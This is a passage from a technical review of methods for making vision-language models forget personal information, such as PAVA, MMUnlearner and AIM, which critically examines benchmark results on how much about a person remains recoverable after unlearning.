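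Fan and colleagues' newer method also requires preparation. It summarises each person's training pictures as a "prototype", a list of numbers kept in a memory outside the main model. To forget someone, the developer deletes their prototype and briefly retrains the model using one picture of them and the retain set. Deletion and retraining together were up to 54.8 times faster than full retraining, not counting the preparation. Deleting the prototype doesn't by itself remove what the model's parameters contain about the person. A developer would also have to keep a prototype for everyone in the training set to be able to delete anyone, and the researchers treat the prototypes as sensitive data.

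Most of the other methods in this section also need data about other people. Maini and colleagues suggest that the best retain data are probably those most similar to the forget set. To make a model forget one private individual safely, a developer may therefore need photographs of and facts about many others, who might not want their data used either.

### One request, one person

Unlearning the bookkeeper's data does not protect her colleagues on the same staff page. Each of them would have to find out that the model might contain information about them, make a request, and supply a photograph. Unlearning can also become less effective as more people are removed. Sun and colleagues compared removing one person with removing five, across five models and four kinds of test. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, more information about the targets could still be recovered after removing five people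 than after removing one.

Maini and colleagues are fairly optimistic about people who appear only a few times in the training data, because removing so little should do less harm to the rest of the model. But a model may know nothing about such a person, and the developer would then risk damaging it without removing anything. Suppose the model had never learned where the bookkeeper lives and gave "Elmsworth" a probability of one in a million. Gradient ascent would still push at almost full strength, since 1 − p is close to 1. NPO wouldn't prevent this, because its weight depends on how far the probability has fallen since unlearning began, so it always starts at 1.

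A developer could first ask the model to identify a private person and compare its response with her real address. If they match, the developer could try to limit damage to the model's other abilities by changing only the parameters that seem to store that information.

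## Can knowledge of a person be located and edited out?

Researchers looking for the parameters that store the bookkeeper's address mostly search the VLM's language model, or decoder. The decoder is a stack of layers (32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B), each with two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the input, for instance from the picture to the question. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Earlier research on text models suggests that MLPs play a large part in recalling facts.

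Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) used three tests in *Where Identity Lives* to find where VLMs store facts about people. They first trained the models to memorise the profiles of invented people in MLLMU-Bench, which also includes a portrait of each person.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing shows which parts of a model carry the information behind an answer. For the bookkeeper, it would take three runs:

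1. **Clean run.** The model gets her portrait and the question "Where does this person live?" It gives "Elmsworth" a probability of 80%.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researchers swap in somebody else's portrait and keep the question. The probability falls to, say, 0.2%.
3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run, but copy in the output of one component from the clean run. If the probability rises to 4%, that component carried some of the information about who she is.

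The component's indirect effect is

IE = S(restored) − S(corrupted)

where S is the log-probability of the whole answer. In this example it is log 0.04 − log 0.002, or about 3. To trace a typed name, the researchers swap the name instead of the portrait.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the MLPs had their largest effects in layers 0 to 5 for names and in layers 7 to 12 for faces. A name is in the text from the start, but the model has to combine many parts of a picture before a face can affect the answer. Attention mattered most in later layers, at the last position before the answer, which suggests that it gathers information the MLPs have already retrieved.

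### Weight transplant and Fisher overlap

A layer can carry information that another layer stores. To distinguish carrying from storing, Ko and colleagues copied weights from a version of LLaVA that had learned the profiles into the version from before it learned them. If the copied weights store the facts, the earlier version should start to answer correctly.

Copying only the MLP weights restored about 79% of the improvement from copying both MLP and attention weights, while copying only the attention weights restored 58%. These add up to more than 100%, so the MLP and attention weights must overlap in what they store. The largest gains came from the MLPs in layers 8 to 15, which partly match the layers found by tracing for faces.

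Fisher overlap estimates how much damage an edit might do. For each parameter, the researchers calculated the gradient of the answer's score and squared it. A large value means that a small change to the parameter would strongly affect the answer. They did this for questions that require knowing the person, such as where she lives, and for questions that require only looking, such as the colour of her hair. The overlap for one part of the model is the cosine between the two lists of values:

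ρ = cos(F_knowledge, F_visual)

If three parameters have the values 9, 1 and 0 for the address and 0, 1 and 9 for hair colour, the overlap is about 0.01, so a developer could change the first parameter with little effect on hair colour. If the values for hair colour are instead 8, 2 and 0, the overlap is 0.99. Ko and colleagues found the highest overlap in the image encoder and projector, less in the decoder's attention, and the least in the decoder's MLPs.

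Tracing selects nearly the same layers whichever people the researchers test. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the top seven layers were the same for four of five separate groups of people, and the fifth group's differed by one layer. The tests therefore show where a model handles facts about people in general, but they don't find a place specific to any one person.

### PAVA

Ko and colleagues built a method on these results, Pathway-Aware Visual-attribute Anchoring (PAVA). It changes only the MLPs in the quarter of the decoder's layers with the largest tracing effects for faces, and minimises

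L = L_NPO + λ·L_anchor

The first term is the NPO loss on questions about the person's facts. The second trains the model to repeat its earlier answers to questions about what is visible in the same photographs, with λ set to 3. For the bookkeeper, this would make the model less likely to answer "Elmsworth" while training it to keep answering that her apron is green. Unlike most of the methods in the previous section, this one doesn't require photographs of other people.

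The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after forgetting 5% of the people. Another language model judged the answers to questions about a photograph, and the figures are the percentage it judged correct.

| Method | Needs data about other people | People to forget | Other invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Gradient difference | Yes | 54.0 | 87.9 |
| KL minimisation | Yes | 72.0 | 83.7 |
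| Gradient ascent | No | 40.0 | 61.2 |
| NPO | No | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| PAVA | No | 36.0 | 74.9 |

PAVA caused the most forgetting and did less damage than the other methods that use only the forget set, but it still lowered scores by 8.5 percentage points for people who had not asked to be forgotten. The scores for forgotten people are all multiples of two, as they would be with 50 questions, so PAVA's lead over gradient ascent may be a difference of only two answers. Each result comes from a single training run.

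For someone who asked the developer to delete her data, 36% accuracy means that the model still answers more than one question in three correctly. If that rate applied independently to each question about the bookkeeper, a user who asked for three different facts would have a 74% chance of getting at least one correct answer. The user wouldn't know which answer to believe, but could check a town against a public directory. The 36% is also an average, so the model may have forgotten some people completely and others hardly at all.

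However, the judge marked an answer correct if it shared any specific fact with the truth, so "possibly from New Zealand" was marked correct for someone born in Wellington. A model that had never seen the profiles would sometimes be marked correct too, and without that model's score it is hard to say how much of the 36% comes from memory.

Other tests went less well. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to forget 10% of the people, correct answers about them fell only from 89% to 73%. When the newer Qwen3-VL-8B had to forget 5%, correct answers about those people fell from 80% to 62%, and correct answers about others fell from 83% to 75%.

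Because a model uses different layers for names and faces, removing what it links to a person's face could leave what it links to their name. In a smaller test on LLaVA, Ko and colleagues edited the layers for names first and then those for faces. Before the edits, the model correctly answered only 36% of the questions that named people it was meant to keep knowing about. It answered 34% correctly after both edits, compared with 18% when the researchers updated the whole decoder each time.

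### Pruning neurons and masking weights

Other methods choose smaller pieces than layers. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* introduced MANU, which switches off individual neurons, the units that make up an MLP, in both the image encoder and the decoder. It gives each neuron n a score:

Sₙ = I(forget set, n) / I(retain set, n)

I is the sum of four measures of how the neuron responds to a set of examples. MANU then sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

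Three of the four measures compare a neuron's response to questions with a picture and to questions with text alone. A neuron with an average response of 0.9 to one kind of question and 0.1 to the other scores 0.8 on the first measure, while one that responds equally to both scores 0, however strong its response. These measures seem an odd choice for deleting a person, since a neuron that helps recall the bookkeeper's address from both her face and her name would score low.

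On LLaVA-1.5-7B, MANU reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 51.7% to 41.3% for the 5% of invented people it was meant to forget, and from 46.1% to 43.4% for other invented people. Pruning more neurons mostly reduced accuracy on the people it was not meant to forget. In a test with 10% of the people to forget, pruning 10% of neurons instead of 2% lowered accuracy by another 3.6 percentage points on those people and by 10.7 on everyone else. The paper calls MANU a preliminary study. MANU did worse in Ko and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-VL, where correct answers about other people fell from 83.4% to 45.7%.

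*MMUnlearner* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2025) selects individual weights to change. It squares each weight's gradient, as in the Fisher overlap test, once for questions about photographs of the people to be forgotten and once for everything the model should keep. The forgetting step changes a weight only if the first value is at least as large as the second. The resulting list of ones and zeros, called a saliency mask, blocks updates that would mostly affect other knowledge.

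As in Single Image Unlearning, the model is meant to still give facts about the forgotten people when the user asks about them by name. On LLaVA, accuracy on questions with a forgotten person's photograph fell from 45.8% to 31.2%, while accuracy on the same kind of question about other people fell by one percentage point. On Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy fell from 55.2% to 44.0% for forgotten people and stayed at 56.0% for others.

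### Removing one fact

The bookkeeper may want the model to forget her address but remember her occupation, since that information brings her clients. *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this attribute-level unlearning and introduces a benchmark for it built from the MLLMU-Bench profiles. Removing one fact is harder than removing a whole profile because the facts to keep are linked to the same face and come up in similar questions.

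Their method, CLRP, doesn't change any weights. It uses a form of causal tracing to choose one layer, then finds directions in that layer's output that vary a lot for the unwanted fact and little for the others. If the columns of V are those directions, the model replaces the layer's output h with hP while it answers, where

P = (1 + ε)I − VVᵀ

With a small ε, this flattens the chosen directions almost completely, like George and colleagues' projection for CLIP embeddings.

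With CLRP, LLaVA-1.5-7B filled in missing short facts, such as a town or an employer, correctly 4% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% with four standard unlearning methods. Its accuracy on other facts about the same people was 40%, about the same as with the best of the four. But when the model answered in full sentences, its answers overlapped with the truth by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two of the standard methods scored below 0.2. The model was therefore still fairly likely to reveal the missing fact in a full-sentence answer.

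Lin and colleagues don't claim to have erased anything from the model. A company could use CLRP in its own product, but like the earlier projection, CLRP offers little protection once people can download the model.

### Encoder or decoder

PAVA does not edit the image encoder because of the encoder's high Fisher overlap, whereas *AIM* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) edits only the encoder. The disagreement is odd because the same five researchers wrote both papers.

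AIM works in two stages. The researchers first learn a faint pattern, T, that makes the model answer "I don't know" to questions about identity when they add it to the forgotten people's photographs. They then train the encoder so that an ordinary photograph V produces the same features as V + T did before, by minimising the average of

‖E(V; θ) − E(V + T; θ₀)‖²

where E is the encoder, θ₀ its original parameters and θ its new ones. To protect other people, AIM makes smaller changes in directions that strongly affect their features. It gets this information from a statistic that the developer must calculate right after the original training, so AIM can't help with a model for which nobody did this.

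An early experiment suggested that the encoder could be a reasonable place to intervene. A pattern that the researchers trained on four identity questions made LLaVA decline every other identity question about the same photographs, but only 10% of questions about what was visible. After the full AIM procedure, 83% of LLaVA's answers about visible details in the forgotten people's photographs kept their meaning, compared with 66% after NPO and 33% after MMUnlearner. High overlap may lead to damage, but AIM seems to have avoided much of it by limiting its changes.

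Both papers report results for LLaVA on ReMem, another benchmark of invented people, and their scores before unlearning are nearly identical. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the right keyword.

| Method | People to forget | People to forget, new pictures and rephrased questions | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 93 | 100 |
| PAVA (decoder) | 37 | 38 | 96 |
| AIM (encoder) | 30 | 45 | 77 |

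Here the decoder edit did much less harm to the model's knowledge of other people. It would be a mistake to read too much into this, though, because the gradient difference method left 33% of the forgotten answers correct in one paper and none in the other. Settings can evidently matter as much as the method.

Huo and colleagues compared the two locations within one experiment on LLaVA, using the same saliency method.

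| Part updated | People to forget | Other invented people | Real-world pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 45.2 | 47.4 |
| Decoder and projector | 30.4 | 43.2 | 46.5 |
| Image encoder | 33.6 | 42.4 | 38.3 |

Both edits made the model forget about equally well, but editing the encoder lowered the model's score on real-world pictures by nine points. The researchers attribute the drop to their mask, which did not account for such pictures. AIM's accuracy on questions about real celebrities fell by only about one point, which supports that explanation.

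These results are compatible if the encoder distinguishes the bookkeeper's face from others and the decoder connects it with "Elmsworth". Breaking either step stops the answer, so a successful edit to the encoder doesn't show that her address was stored there. The transplant test doesn't show where it was stored either, because Ko and colleagues copied only decoder weights. The choice of which component to edit does affect what remains. After AIM, the unchanged language model can still give her address to someone who asks for it by her name. PAVA leaves the encoder unchanged, so anyone who uses the encoder directly can compare her photographs as well as before. AIM might make that harder, but Lee and colleagues didn't test face verification.

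### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a developer should edit a fact where the model stores it. In GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion parameters, they traced 652 facts that the model knew, then replaced each with a false one at several different layers. They mainly used ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in one MLP.

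Tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer the researchers tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. That would be enough to correct an outdated fact, but the bookkeeper's address might still be in the model after such an edit.

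It may help to edit the layers that look up a fact instead of those that later extract it for the answer, as *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes. If the model still looks up the fact, someone could find another way to extract it.

Ko and colleagues say they added the transplant test because of the GPT-J result. They also checked whether their choice of layers mattered by applying the same NPO update, without the anchor, to different parts of Qwen2.5-VL.

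| Part updated | People to forget | Other invented people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| MLPs with the largest tracing effects | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| MLPs with middling effects | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| MLPs with the smallest effects | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Random MLPs | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention with the largest effects | 74.0 | 76.5 |

The MLPs that ranked highest in the tracing test were clearly the best ones to edit. The model broke down when the researchers edited the lowest-ranked or random MLPs, although a gentler update might have worked better on those. Attention also had a strong peak in the tracing test, but editing it removed little knowledge of the person, so a developer relying on tracing alone could have edited the wrong part of the model.

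Ko and colleagues used tracing averaged over many people to choose a layer once for the whole model. This is consistent with what Hase and colleagues found on GPT-J: the choice of layer matters a great deal, but tracing a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it.

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, which makes all of these methods hard to check. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained text models on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, split into six groups. In most of the model, each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the weights. They then scored unlearning methods on whether they changed the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

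The best existing method, a variant of NPO, scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model. Two methods that first look for the right location did no better. When the researchers specified which weights a simple gradient difference method should change, it scored 0.915, produced about as much forgetting as the best method, and did less damage to the model's general abilities. The email addresses were also harder to recover afterwards, but the method had no such advantage for phone numbers and driving licence numbers.

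Precise editing therefore seems worthwhile if a developer knows which weights to edit, but the existing methods in this test did not find them. The test did not include PAVA, and facts in an ordinary model may be spread over many more weights than in this experiment. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data could confine what the model learns from it to chosen parameters from the start. To do that for the bookkeeper, a developer would have to recognise her staff portrait as sensitive among billions of other pictures.

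## Does an unlearned model forget the whole person?

After unlearning, a model might give the wrong address when shown the bookkeeper's portrait but still give the right one when someone types her name. It might also give her name when someone types her address, or name her friends. A developer who tests the model only with the portrait could therefore wrongly conclude that it has forgotten her. Whether a test catches this depends on which questions the researchers ask and whom the model has to forget, and most tests use fictional people.

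### Teaching a model about people in order to remove them

In most tests of unlearning in VLMs, researchers fine-tune a model on profiles of invented people, make it unlearn some of them, and then question it about all of them. Using invented people avoids using real people's data, and the researchers know exactly which facts they taught the model.

*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that several methods in the previous section used. It has 500 invented people with computer-generated faces, plus 153 celebrities to check for unintended damage. Each person has seven questions with a picture and seven without. A separate test set contains reworded questions and pictures from new angles of the people the model is meant to forget.

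Using gradient ascent to make LLaVA forget 5% of the invented people lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them from 51.7% to 44.4%. Its accuracy also fell from 46.1% to 39.1% for the other invented people and from 51.8% to 45.6% for the celebrities. All three groups dropped by six or seven percentage points, so the model hadn't selectively forgotten the people it was meant to forget.

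*CLEAR* (2024) adds portraits of the 200 fictional authors in *TOFU*, with about 3,800 questions with a picture and 4,000 without. Its main conclusion is that unlearning is harder in VLMs than earlier work suggested. Research on safety training had found that changing a model's behaviour on text was enough to change its behaviour on pictures, but the CLEAR results cast doubt on this for unlearning. However, Huo and colleagues found that CLEAR's portraits of the same author don't always look like the same person, which makes results on the benchmark unstable.

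UMU-Bench also has 500 invented people. According to *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it compares unlearning from text, from pictures and from both, and tests each with both kinds of question, which shows when a model has forgotten something in one form but not the other. SALMUBench tests encoders like CLIP instead of full VLMs. According to Sun and colleagues, the encoder must forget associations between invented people and their attributes. This matters to anyone who uses the encoder directly, without a language model that could refuse.

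### Forgetting in text and forgetting in pictures

Liu, Chen and colleagues measured how well forgetting carries over between text and pictures. They chose 250 real people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models recognised from both a name and a picture. They then made Qwen3-VL-8B unlearn facts about them, using text alone or text with pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after unlearning with NPO, which caused the most forgetting of the four methods tested.

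| | Text questions | Picture questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| After unlearning from text | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| After unlearning with pictures | 62.9 | 45.2 |

Unlearning from text barely carried over to pictures. Accuracy on picture questions fell by 11.6 points for the subjects the model was meant to forget and by 11.9 points for those it was meant to remember, so the drop looks like general damage. In one example, the model answered in text that it didn't know exactly where the singer Taylor Swift was born, then correctly named the town when shown her photograph. Unlearning with pictures carried over better, lowering accuracy on text questions by 22.2 points for the targets and 12.5 points for the others.

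Liu, Chen and colleagues also asked questions that need a second step, such as which country somebody's birthplace is in. After unlearning from text, the model still answered 53.1% of these correctly when asked in text, down from 69.7%. Accuracy on direct questions fell by more than twice as much.

In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare a model's failures on text and pictures to tell what a method has removed. A model that fails only when given a picture has lost the connection between the appearance and the facts, while one that also fails when given the name has lost more of the facts themselves. They tested nine methods on 139 real-world concepts: people, landmarks, car brands and fruits.

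RMU, which scrambles a model's internal response to the forget set, was the clearest case of the first kind. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions with a picture from 88.8% to 2.5%, but accuracy on text questions only from 86.3% to 83.9%. A model not trained on these subjects would sometimes pick the right answer by chance, so 2.5% suggests that the RMU model was avoiding the right answer or not giving a usable one. Gradient difference removed more of the facts, leaving 13.9% accuracy with a picture and 31.1% in text, but it also reduced accuracy on pictures of other concepts from 86.7% to 56.7%.

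RMU's result would give the bookkeeper some protection against a stranger who has only the photograph from the fair, but almost none against somebody who has matched that photograph to her captioned portrait and can now type her name.

The choice of parameters to update seems to explain part of this gap. In *PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025), gradient ascent on both the projector and the language model of LLaVA-1.5-13B reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 9.6% with a picture and from 76.8% to 35.2% in text. Updating only the language model reduced accuracy to 24.8% with a picture and 33.2% in text. The projector handles only pictures, so changing it can easily make the model fail on them without removing any facts. However, updating only the language model did more damage to general image understanding, where the score fell from 75.1 to 48.8, compared with 71.1 when both parts were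 updated.

This shortcut is less useful when a model must forget only some facts about a person. Guang and colleagues tried to make Qwen3-VL-8B forget sensitive facts about public figures but keep the rest. The model still had to connect each face with the facts it was keeping, so breaking that connection would have counted as damage. With gradient difference, accuracy on the sensitive facts fell by almost the same amount with a picture (from 65.3% to 34.8%) as in text (from 60.2% to 31.2%), and accuracy on the other facts didn't fall. The same method hardly worked when each person had a different list of facts to forget. Several language models had drawn up those lists on the public figures' behalf.

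### One person, four kinds of question

Sun and colleagues designed IDUnlearn-Bench, released in September 2026, to test whether someone can still find a forgotten person by another route. It has 60 invented people, each with about 24 images: portraits in different poses and clothes, fingerprints, and documents such as travel and medical records. The researchers taught VLMs about these people with 10,050 questions and answers, then tested the models on 4,860 separate questions.

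One of the 60 is Anna Schmidt. Her profile includes an identity number, a cholesterol test and a friend called Maria Rodriguez. After a model has supposedly forgotten her, the benchmark tests it in four ways:

- **Attribute access** goes from the person to a fact. The tester gives her name, face or fingerprint and asks, for instance, what medical examination she had.
- **Identity access** goes from a fact to the person. The tester gives an identity number or a medical record and asks whose it is. In some versions, the researchers have masked the name on the document.
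- **Identity binding** tests whether the model links two pieces of evidence. The tester might show two portraits of her, or a portrait and a document, and ask whether they belong to the same person.
- **Identity reconstruction** combines clues about relationships. The tester might ask who her friend is, or how the person in a photograph is related to her.

The researchers tested seven families of unlearning methods on six models: three sizes of Qwen3-VL, two of LLaVA-1.5 and one of Llama 3.2. Several methods had very little effect. MANU, for example, left attribute access at 98.57% on all three Qwen models, the same as before unlearning. This may be partly due to the settings, because the researchers did not tune each method to each model. Chew and colleagues found that KL minimisation looked useless compared with RMU at one learning rate but clearly better than RMU at another.

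MMUnlearner had a much larger effect, and its results best show how forgetting can differ between the four kinds of question. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the version of MMUnlearner that changes only the language model reduced attribute access from 98.57% to 44.76% for five forgotten people. Identity reconstruction was still 75.56%, so the model could answer most questions about these people's relationships even though it could no longer answer most direct questions about them.

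Reconstruction had risen from 71.11%, but only by two correct answers out of the 45 such questions about the five people. One possible reason it didn't fall is that the model still held information about the forgotten people's friends. If Maria Rodriguez's profile also records her friendship with Anna, training the model to remember Maria would help it remember Anna too. The same could happen to the bookkeeper if her colleagues' profiles mention her.

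### Compared with a model that never learned

As with PAVA, these scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many questions a model that has never seen the profiles would get right by guessing, or perhaps by reading the answers off a document. Sun and colleagues measured this baseline by testing each model before teaching it the profiles. The table shows results, in percent, for the same version of MMUnlearner on the five forgotten people.

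| Model and task | Untrained | Taught | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, attribute access | 10.48 | 98.57 | 44.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, identity access | 20.91 | 70.00 | 49.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, reconstruction | 24.44 | 71.11 | 75.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, attribute access | 8.10 | 98.57 | 14.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, identity access | 13.64 | 70.00 | 20.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reconstruction | 28.89 | 71.11 | 33.33 |
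| LLaVA-1.5-7B, attribute access | 13.33 | 98.57 | 42.38 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, identity access | 29.09 | 70.00 | 11.82 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, reconstruction | 62.22 | 75.56 | 13.33 |

After unlearning, the 4B model kept about 39% of the gain from teaching in attribute access, 57% in identity access, and all of it in reconstruction. The 8B model kept only 7% to 11% on each task. Sun and colleagues point out that reconstruction also stayed above direct access in the 8B model, but its reconstruction score of 33.33% is only two correct answers above the untrained model's. Unlearning also sharply reduced the 8B model's attribute access for the other 55 people, from 100% to 64%, compared with 94% after unlearning in the 4B model.

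LLaVA scored far below its baseline on two of the tasks. It answered 6 of the 45 reconstruction questions correctly, while an untrained copy answered 28. A model that had never been trained on these people would not score so low, so someone comparing LLaVA with the untrained copy could tell that something had been deleted.

The baseline for the smallest Qwen model is unreliable. The paper gives its reconstruction score as 56.69% in one table and 26.77% in another, although both are for the same untrained model and nearly the same people. The matching figure for the five forgotten people, 27.78%, would require 12.5 correct answers out of 45. So it is unclear how much of this model's ability to reconstruct identities came from the profiles.

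Some facts are also much easier to guess than others. Averaged over all versions of MMUnlearner on five models, someone who tried every available route could still get the right gender for all the forgotten people and the right medication for 98.67% of them. For addresses and identity numbers, the figures were 32.00% and 30.67%. The high figure for medication means little, since 41 of the 60 people take none. The figure for gender may also be too high, because the scoring accepts any response that contains the reference answer, so "female" counts as correct when the reference is "male".

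### Asking the question backwards

A model can stop answering "What is Anna Schmidt's identity number?" and still answer "Whose identity number is this?" Sun and colleagues tested this on facts that the taught models could recall in both directions. After unlearning with the language version of MMUnlearner, Qwen3-VL-8B could still recall the fact from the person in 4% of cases, and the person from the fact in 60%. For the 4B model, the figures were 40% and 100%.

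If the reversed questions come from the 110 identity access questions about the forgotten people, the 60% covers at most about 36 questions, because the 8B model answered only 22 of the 110 (20%). The untrained model answered 15 of the 110, and the paper doesn't say how many of those 15 were reversed questions. The pattern also doesn't hold for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered no reversed questions after unlearning but could still recall a fifth of the facts in the forward direction.

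Trying several ways of identifying the person to the model makes a larger difference. After the same unlearning method, prompting Qwen3-VL-2B with the name recovered 25% of the facts that the taught model had known, compared with 41% for a fingerprint and 55% for a face. At least one of the three worked for 71% of the facts, so a test that used only the name would have missed almost two thirds of the facts recoverable with all three. In the 8B model, each recovered less than 16% alone, and the three together recovered 25%.

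A reverse question could harm the bookkeeper as much as a forward one. Someone with a document that shows her address but not her name could ask the model who lives there. A developer who had tested only the forward question would not know about this risk.

### Linking two pictures, or just saying yes

The most surprising result was that MMUnlearner improved the model's identity binding. Before unlearning, Qwen3-VL-2B correctly linked 42.5% of the pairs of evidence about the five people. After unlearning with the method's three versions, it linked 70.0%, 85.0% and 92.5%. Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning can make one privacy risk worse while reducing others.

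But every pair in this task belongs to the same person, so a model that always answers "yes" would score 100%. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" for all 480 pairs before anyone had taught it about these people. The researchers therefore leave LLaVA out of their conclusions about binding.

A greater tendency to answer "yes" could also explain most of the rise in the Qwen model. For the 55 people it was not meant to forget, the share of pairs it linked rose from 34.1% before unlearning to 54.3%, 74.3% and 73.6% in the three unlearned versions. The average rise was 33 percentage points for these people and 40 for the forgotten people. Unlearning seems to have made the model more likely to say that any two pieces of evidence match, though this does not explain why the rise was somewhat larger for the forgotten people.

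Qwen3-VL-8B is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. After the language version of MMUnlearner, its score rose from 65.0% to 77.5% for the forgotten people but fell from 52.3% to 30.2% for everyone else, which a general drift towards "yes" can't explain. However, the rise is only five pairs out of 40, all from the same five people.

The baselines are another reason for doubt, because Qwen3-VL-8B linked none of the pairs without any teaching, even though some of them are two images of the same person. Estrada-Real and colleagues found that the same model matches faces well when it gives a similarity score. Its score of zero here must largely reflect how it responds to this yes-or-no question, for example by answering "no" when unsure. Adding pairs from different people would show whether a higher score means the model links images better or just answers "yes" more often.

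### Removing several people

A developer who gets one deletion request will probably get more. Sun and colleagues usually recovered more information after removing five people than after removing one. They conclude that tests with a single person underestimate what remains. The table shows attribute access after unlearning with the language version of MMUnlearner, both for the people the model was meant to forget and for everyone else.

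| Model | One removed: forgotten | One removed: others | Five removed: forgotten | Five removed: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 14.29 | 61.86 | 40.00 | 79.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.81 | 68.64 | 44.76 | 93.68 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.19 | 66.87 | 14.29 | 64.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.57 | 95.84 | 42.38 | 94.46 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 69.05 | 98.47 | 42.38 | 94.55 |

The two smaller Qwen models retained more information about the targets when five people were removed instead of one, but they also retained more about everyone else, so the update was apparently just weaker. LLaVA-1.5-7B is the clearest example of removal getting harder, because it retained more about the targets while losing about as much information about other people. The two largest models retained less about the targets after five people were removed. The one-person results come from 42 questions about a single profile,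 so they also depend on who that person was.

In practice, people also ask to be forgotten at different times. Kawakami and colleagues taught LLaVA-1.5-13B about 100 invented people, then made it forget 50 of them, either all at once or in five batches of ten. Forgetting all 50 at once reduced its general image understanding by at most about 10%. After five batches, the model had lost almost all of its general ability and almost everything it knew about the people it was meant to remember. A developer could avoid this by collecting requests and processing them together, but the bookkeeper would then have to wait until enough other people had asked.

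### Do invented people stand in for real ones?

A model can't forget people it never learned, and *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on MLLMU-Bench or a similar benchmark, FIUBench, had not properly memorised the invented people. The models gave these people's names a much lower probability than the names of 20 public figures whom LLaVA already knew. Causal tracing showed clearly which layers handled the public figures' identities, but found only weak, scattered effects for the people in FIUBench.

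Kwon and colleagues give two reasons. Each invented person has too few training questions, and nearly all of the questions require the model to recognise the face and then recall a fact. In a small experiment with one person, exact recall improved as they increased the number of questions from 20 to 200. It was best when 70% of the questions gave the person's name. They built ReMem on these findings, with 100 images and 100 questions for each of 20 people.

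This helps explain why LLaVA answered only about half of the MLLMU-Bench questions correctly before unlearning, no better than it did for celebrities it had not been further trained on. IDUnlearn-Bench mostly avoids this problem. After training, nearly all the models correctly answered at least 98% of direct questions about the people they would have to forget. But Llama 3.2 linked only 2.5% of those people's pairs after training, so its binding score can't show whether it forgot anything.

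Even well-memorised invented people may be unusually easy to remove. Chew and colleagues ran NPO with the same settings on real faces that the models already knew and on invented people from CLEAR that the models had just learned. Most of the new knowledge disappeared in the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real people faded much more slowly. Real and invented landmarks showed the same pattern. The average difference across eight methods was smaller, because some methods did almost nothing and others destroyed the model.

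They also give a mathematical reason. If a developer has just taught a model about Anna Schmidt, going back to the parameters from before the lesson removes her without costing that earlier model anything. No such earlier version exists for somebody the model learned about in its original training. Let γ be how far the model's score on the target must fall, and K the most that the score can change for each unit of distance the parameters move. The parameters must then move a distance of at least γ/K. If moving a distance d lowers the score on other knowledge by at least μd²/2 − ε₀d, the cost of forgetting is

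cost ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

Here μ describes how quickly changes do harm, and ε₀ limits how much the model could gain from small changes. The harm is above zero as long as ε₀ is smaller than μγ/(2K). If ε₀ is close to zero, doubling the drop in the score quadruples the minimum harm.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a large enough change in any direction damages other knowledge, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is strong. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a method like PAVA or MMUnlearner looks for changes that do little damage elsewhere.

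Making a model forget people damaged its general ability much more in some experiments than in others. When Kawakami and colleagues made LLaVA-1.5-13B forget 20 celebrities it had learned well, it lost more than 90% of its general image understanding. But they seem to have used low-rank adaptation, which limits how much a model can change, only in their tests with invented people, so the type of update could account for some of the difference between experiments. Forgetting real people evidently doesn't have to ruin a model, since the gradient difference method did little damage to general ability in Guang and colleagues' test with public figures. But anyone who typed a name could still get the facts from that model.

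Unlike tests with invented people, tests with real people also lack a baseline, because nobody outside the company that trained Qwen3-VL can produce a copy that has never seen a particular celebrity. Without such a copy for comparison, researchers can't tell whether the unlearned model's correct answers are lucky guesses or remaining knowledge.

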